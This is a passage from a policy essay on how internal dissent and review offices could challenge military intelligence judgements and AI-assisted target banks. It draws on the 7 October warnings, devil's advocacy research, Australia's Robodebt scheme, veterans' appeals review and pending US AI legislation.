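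His words come from a letter he wrote on 3 December, after the outcome was known. The September notes remain unpublished, so it is hard to judge how strongly he argued his case or what he asked his readers to do. According to the headline of a Channel 12 report, he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is well short of a mass invasion. A general who accepted everything he wrote would still have had to decide where to send troops and how many.

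No one appears to have acted on the warnings. The department had been reduced to one civilian employee and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre that works for the government. Hanauer and Connell consider that far too few to test Israel's assessments of all its enemies. The department still presented its thesis to the head of Aman in person, and they doubt that more staff would have helped in this case, since leaders who had heard the argument were unwilling to be persuaded.

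It isn't publicly known whether the two notes were formal devil's advocate papers. Under the 2008 procedure, the research division would have had to answer such papers in writing. Neither account mentions a reply.

Two other challenges were due after the Jewish holidays. Amit Saar, the head of the research division, said he had drafted a letter warning the prime minister that Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas thought the time was right to attack. He meant to send it after Simchat Torah, the holiday on which Hamas attacked. Aryeh Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, says he arranged a discussion to question the belief that Hamas could not or would not raid Israel. According to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed*, he scheduled it for after the holidays and did not invite the non-commissioned officer from Unit 8200 who had been warning about Hamas's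 exercises. Both men were defending their own records, Amidror in a court case over his dismissal. Still, both delays were easy to allow because neither challenge suspended anything, and the army could leave its forces where they were in the meantime.

By the night of the attack, the chief of staff was no longer hearing about the disagreement. Ilnai (2026) reports in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* that at 3:20 a.m. an aide told Herzi Halevi that all intelligence officials were "unanimous that Hamas is in routine mode". The aide was summarising how officials had read that night's signs, and perhaps nobody had asked the review department about them. Halevi had doubts of his own and, about three hours before the attack, ordered Aman to re-examine its information sceptically. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request by a senior leader for an alternative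 analysis of Gaza.

The case is famous because the warning came true. Nobody has published how many of the department's earlier warnings did not come true, and a commander who had received several of those would have had some reason to discount the next one. The episode is good evidence that a correct challenge can reach the right people and fail, but much weaker evidence of how often they should have listened.

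### What Israel has changed

Israel's earlier reforms give little reason for optimism. In *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, a Hoover Institution policy brief, Roll (2025) finds that most of the Agranat Commission's recommendations did not become established, because Aman resisted them and politicians had their own reasons not to pursue them. The review department is one of the few that survived.

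The army published part of its internal review of the 2023 failure in February 2025. In Roll's summary, Aman had information that contradicted its view of Hamas but did not use it to challenge that view. JNS's *IDF chief takes first step toward holding brass accountable for Oct. 7* reports that a team of experts later assessed 25 of the army's investigations and rejected five, including those on the mistaken conception of Hamas and on the night before the attack. These were the investigations most likely to explain what happened to the September warnings.

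Dozens of serving intelligence reservists wrote to Israel's state comptroller that "no structured system has been established to ensure dissenting voices are heard" and asked for a critical oversight body inside the army (Ynetnews, *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*). The request is odd because Aman has had such a body for about 50 years. Either the reservists thought it useless or they were no longer aware of it, which Sternberg and colleagues warn can happen with a review body that seldom publishes.

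In October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave the officer from Unit 8200 a certificate of appreciation and told senior commanders not to allow "a culture of pleasing", Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says military learning from disaster*. The army says Aman has adopted built-in self-doubt and gives minority assessments more prominence, according to Ynetnews' *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure*. Neither article mentions a larger review department or a stronger duty to respond to that department's challenges.

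These reforms concern warning, and no public account describes Aman questioning its target bank in the same way. For targets, its field intelligence branch is instead introducing tools that significantly shorten the time between identifying a target and directing fire at it, according to Ynetnews' *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield*. An army can reasonably want to judge its enemy's intentions more slowly while firing faster at an enemy who is about to disappear.

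### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

Leaders may discount a professional critic because they know that criticism is the critic's job. Psychologists have tested this in experiments on devil's advocacy, and in a 1990 meta-analysis the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled the results. Participants typically worked on a business problem with an expert's plan, and some also received a critique of the plan. On average, those who saw the critique made better decisions than those who had only the plan.

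David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found in 1986 that groups using devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups seeking consensus. But members of the devil's advocacy groups were less satisfied and accepted the outcome less readily.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had agreed to act as devil's advocate. In some of the advocate groups, the other members did not know the advocate's real opinion. In others, they knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned position, or that the advocate held it. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of these advocates. The advocate known to hold the assigned position is uncomfortably close to the head of the review department, who seems to have believed his thesis but argued it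 in a job that required him to disagree.

The closest later test supports this ranking. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups had members who really preferred different options, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop a group from looking mainly for information that supported its favourite option.

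All these people discussed set problems for a short time, with no enemy and no chain of command. Nemeth and her colleagues also measured the ideas people produced, not whether a commander acts on a challenge. The officer from Unit 8200 dissented sincerely, and senior officers dismissed her anyway. If every analyst agrees, there is no sincere dissent to use, and an assigned critic may be the only critic available.

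The experiments are evidence against ordering an office or a language model to object to every nomination to a target bank. They are evidence for shadow analysis, in which reviewers give their real opinion. They matter less when the challenge rests on a count of errors. If 52 of 100 randomly chosen names are wrong, that error rate is just as alarming whether or not the person who counted them was ordered to disagree.

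### Robodebt and the limits of winning single cases

An office that cannot persuade commanders might do better with formal power over individual cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when reviewers have that power but nobody has power over the method that produces the cases.

From 2015 the Australian government used an automated process to look for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. But entitlement depended on actual income in each fortnight. A student might earn A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then honestly report no income while claiming benefits for the other 13. The process would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight, find 13 fortnights of apparently undeclared earnings and calculate a debt.

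This was a clear case of a shared error. People who received a demand could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and in March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Other members reached similar decisions. The department carried out the rulings in those cases without appealing and kept using the method for everybody else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and they did not bind the department in other cases. By not appealing, the department avoided the risk of a public ruling with more authority.

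Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid challenged the method in the Federal Court in 2019. In their first test case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. They then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and eight days later the court declared, with the government's consent, that Amato's debt was invalid. The method had stayed in use for 32 months after Carney's first ruling. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

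A dissent office with power to block single nominations could end up like the tribunal. The targeting unit might accept every objection and delete each name, but keep the rule that put it in the target bank. One remedy would be to require the unit, whenever it accepts an objection, to search for other entries with the same fault and report how many it found.

The comparison with targeting fails because the debtors could contest the demands. Each received a letter, could produce payslips and could become the plaintiff the lawyers needed. A man on a target list does not know he is on it, and many wars end in less than 32 months. The government could also repay most of the money, although a royal commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving demands. An army that learns of its error after a strike cannot undo the harm.

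### A review that improved nothing

Internal review can also run for years without improving decisions. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' appeals against decisions on their benefits. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft opinions. If an attorney found a legal error, the team wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the opinion before issuing it.

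This was an unusually good natural experiment because the team's drafts were selected at random, so the reviewed cases should have resembled the others in every other way. If review worked, courts should have sent fewer of them back. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, tested this with data on nearly 600,000 cases, which implies that the attorneys read between 30,000 and 60,000. They found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. With so many cases, their estimates were precise enough that chance is unlikely to explain the result.

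They think the failure probably resulted from the programme's design. The Board used the same reviews to report its accuracy, so every error an attorney flagged made the Board look worse. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress with "the appearance of accuracy". David Ames is a former chief of the office that did the reviews.

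The Board reported 94 per cent accuracy for 2018, when its output rose from 52,661 decisions to 85,288, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR. If that figure is right, about 5,100 of the 2018 decisions contained legal mistakes. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later found that the Board was still checking a random sample every month but had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

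Something similar may have happened with Lavender, since the army reportedly based its wide use of the lists on its own staff's figure of 90 per cent accuracy. An office that both looks for faults and supplies the accuracy figure its commander quotes will have the same incentive as the Board's attorneys, so someone else should produce the figure.

The study covers the review of individual cases. The attorneys corrected one draft at a time and looked for errors of law, so their failure does not show that a challenge to the Board's rules or training would also have failed. The study also relied on court appeals as its measure, and no court hears appeals against strikes. Unlike a veteran whom the Board wrongly refuses, the victim of a wrongful strike cannot appeal or collect back payments.

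An army could still borrow the design. It could randomly choose which approved nominations the dissent office reviews, then have an independent team check both groups without knowing which the office had reviewed. To detect a fall in wrong entries from 10 to 7 per cent, the team would need about 1,350 nominations in each group. At four hours per check, ten people would need six or seven months. They would have to check the nominations before any strike and report every error immediately, since nobody could defend leaving a known civilian on the list for the sake of an experiment.

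### What stop authority would involve

Stop authority is the formal power to suspend a target nomination, or the whole system that generates nominations, until somebody answers an objection. It would go further than a right to a written reply.

The argument for suspension is that checking takes time. One person needs about ten weeks to check a random sample of 100 names. If the army meanwhile strikes ten wrongly listed people a day, it will have attacked 700 of them before the paper is ready. A suspension in the first week might have helped them, but a good reply in week eleven would come too late.

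How much a suspension disrupts operations depends on what it covers. The arrangement below is only an illustration, because no armed force has published such a rule.

| What stops | Who orders it | Time limit | Main military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nomination | The dissent office's duty officer | 24 hours | The target may move |
| Every entry that depends on one rule or source | The head of the office | 72 hours, then a senior commander decides | Real targets wait along with the wrong ones |
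| The whole generating system | A senior commander, at the office's request | Until staff have checked a random sample | The army runs short of new targets |

A target bank is a stock, so the army can keep striking from it after the system that nominates targets is suspended. If the bank holds 12,000 entries and the army strikes 500 a day, it can go on for 24 days without a new nomination. The suspension therefore barely disrupts operations at first, but it is also nearly useless, because the stored entries came from the same system and have the same faults. For a suspension order to matter, it has to specify whether it covers those entries.

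Suspending every entry that depends on one doubtful source is usually the better choice. In the earlier example of old phone records, it would protect 2,220 wrongly listed people, but the army would also have to leave 3,780 real fighters alone for up to three months while twelve analysts rechecked the files, or for about six weeks with 24 analysts. A commander might reject the suspension for that reason, but would at least have to consider the tradeoff.

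The rule also needs to specify what happens if nobody answers a challenge. The research division never replied to the department's 2010 paper on Egypt, and it faced no consequences. If a hold lapsed at the deadline, a targeting unit could likewise wait it out. If the hold lasted until the office was satisfied, a handful of reviewers could stall a campaign. Sending the question to a named commander at the deadline avoids both problems. The commander could override the objection, but only in writing and with reasons. This would keep responsibility with the commander, where it belongs, and investigators would later know what the commander had been told.

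Strikes that protect troops under fire or hit launchers about to fire cannot wait, so they would need an exemption from any hold. The exemption would have to be narrow, or planners would soon describe every strike as urgent. A hold would do the least harm for targets like Minab, a site that could not move and that planners chose before the campaign began. Taking another day to check it would have had little downside beyond a slightly smaller opening attack.

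The first of three objections I take seriously is that holding back can also get people killed. Ilnai shows that most of the army's orders on the night before 7 October concerned what units must not do. Commanders wanted to protect sensitive sources and avoid provoking Hamas, and one senior air force official went back to sleep after a call advising against any conspicuous action. Those orders had nothing to do with a target bank, but they show that restraint is not automatically safe.

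An office that can stop attacks may become one more step in approving them. Commanders would treat its silence as clearance and press it to release names quickly, and its staff might grow cautious about using a power that could get them fired. It would be safer never to ask the office for approval and to limit its power to faults that affect many entries. Finally, an enemy who learned that a nearby school triggers a hold would have another reason to put launchers beside schools. Armed groups already have that incentive, which is a reason to keep holds short and their exact triggers secret.

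On balance, the strongest case is for a short hold on groups of planned, non-urgent entries that share a suspected fault. The case for a veto over individual strikes is weak because the office would know less than the people it was overruling.

### What current rules allow

No public Israeli rule lets the review department suspend a nomination or a targeting system. Military lawyers have more power. Israel has said in official reports on earlier wars in Gaza that the military advocate general's legal guidance binds commanders, so a lawyer who finds a proposed strike unlawful can stop it. But lawyers cannot use this power to block a lawful targeting rule because it produces many wrong names.

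In the American system, a lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI carry even less force. The director of a GAO review published in October 2026 described them as "a memo", not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The auditors surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The division that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

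The one real hold in American law applies to purchases. A major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until the military has completed operational testing and the testing director has reported on it. The director has no comparable power to suspend software that commanders are already using in a war. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a framework for testing AI models, but the framework gives only a power to examine them, and none of the act's AI provisions is publicly known to let a critic switch off a system that performs badly.

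Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced on 17 March, would not create such a power either. It would prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the prohibition largely excludes software such as Maven, which recommends targets to people who then decide. The bill's separate limit on using AI to target individuals covers only people in the United States.

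*Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, describes the bill as a ban on autonomous weapons killing without human authorisation. The bill's text is looser, because the defence secretary could waive the prohibition for a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that the system was no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent". A system that faithfully applied a commander's loose threshold would pass that test, even if it listed many wrong names. The most useful clause for a challenger requires Congress to be notified within five days if a change to a system with a waiver substantially alters its algorithms or intended targets. Those notices would give outsiders part of the dated log that a review needs.

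The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft defence act for fiscal year 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would require ways to intervene in a covered system or terminate its operation, along with records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. A dissent office could make extensive use of those records. But the draft makes commanders and operators responsible for the use of force, and Liang mentions no right for an outside challenger to make them stop.

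The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, which President Trump ordered in June to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. Congress was still negotiating the final act in the autumn. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the Senate text largely follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027 because the Democrats won November's elections. He could bring the requirements back if the negotiators drop them, and he could add a power to suspend if he decides that records are not enough.
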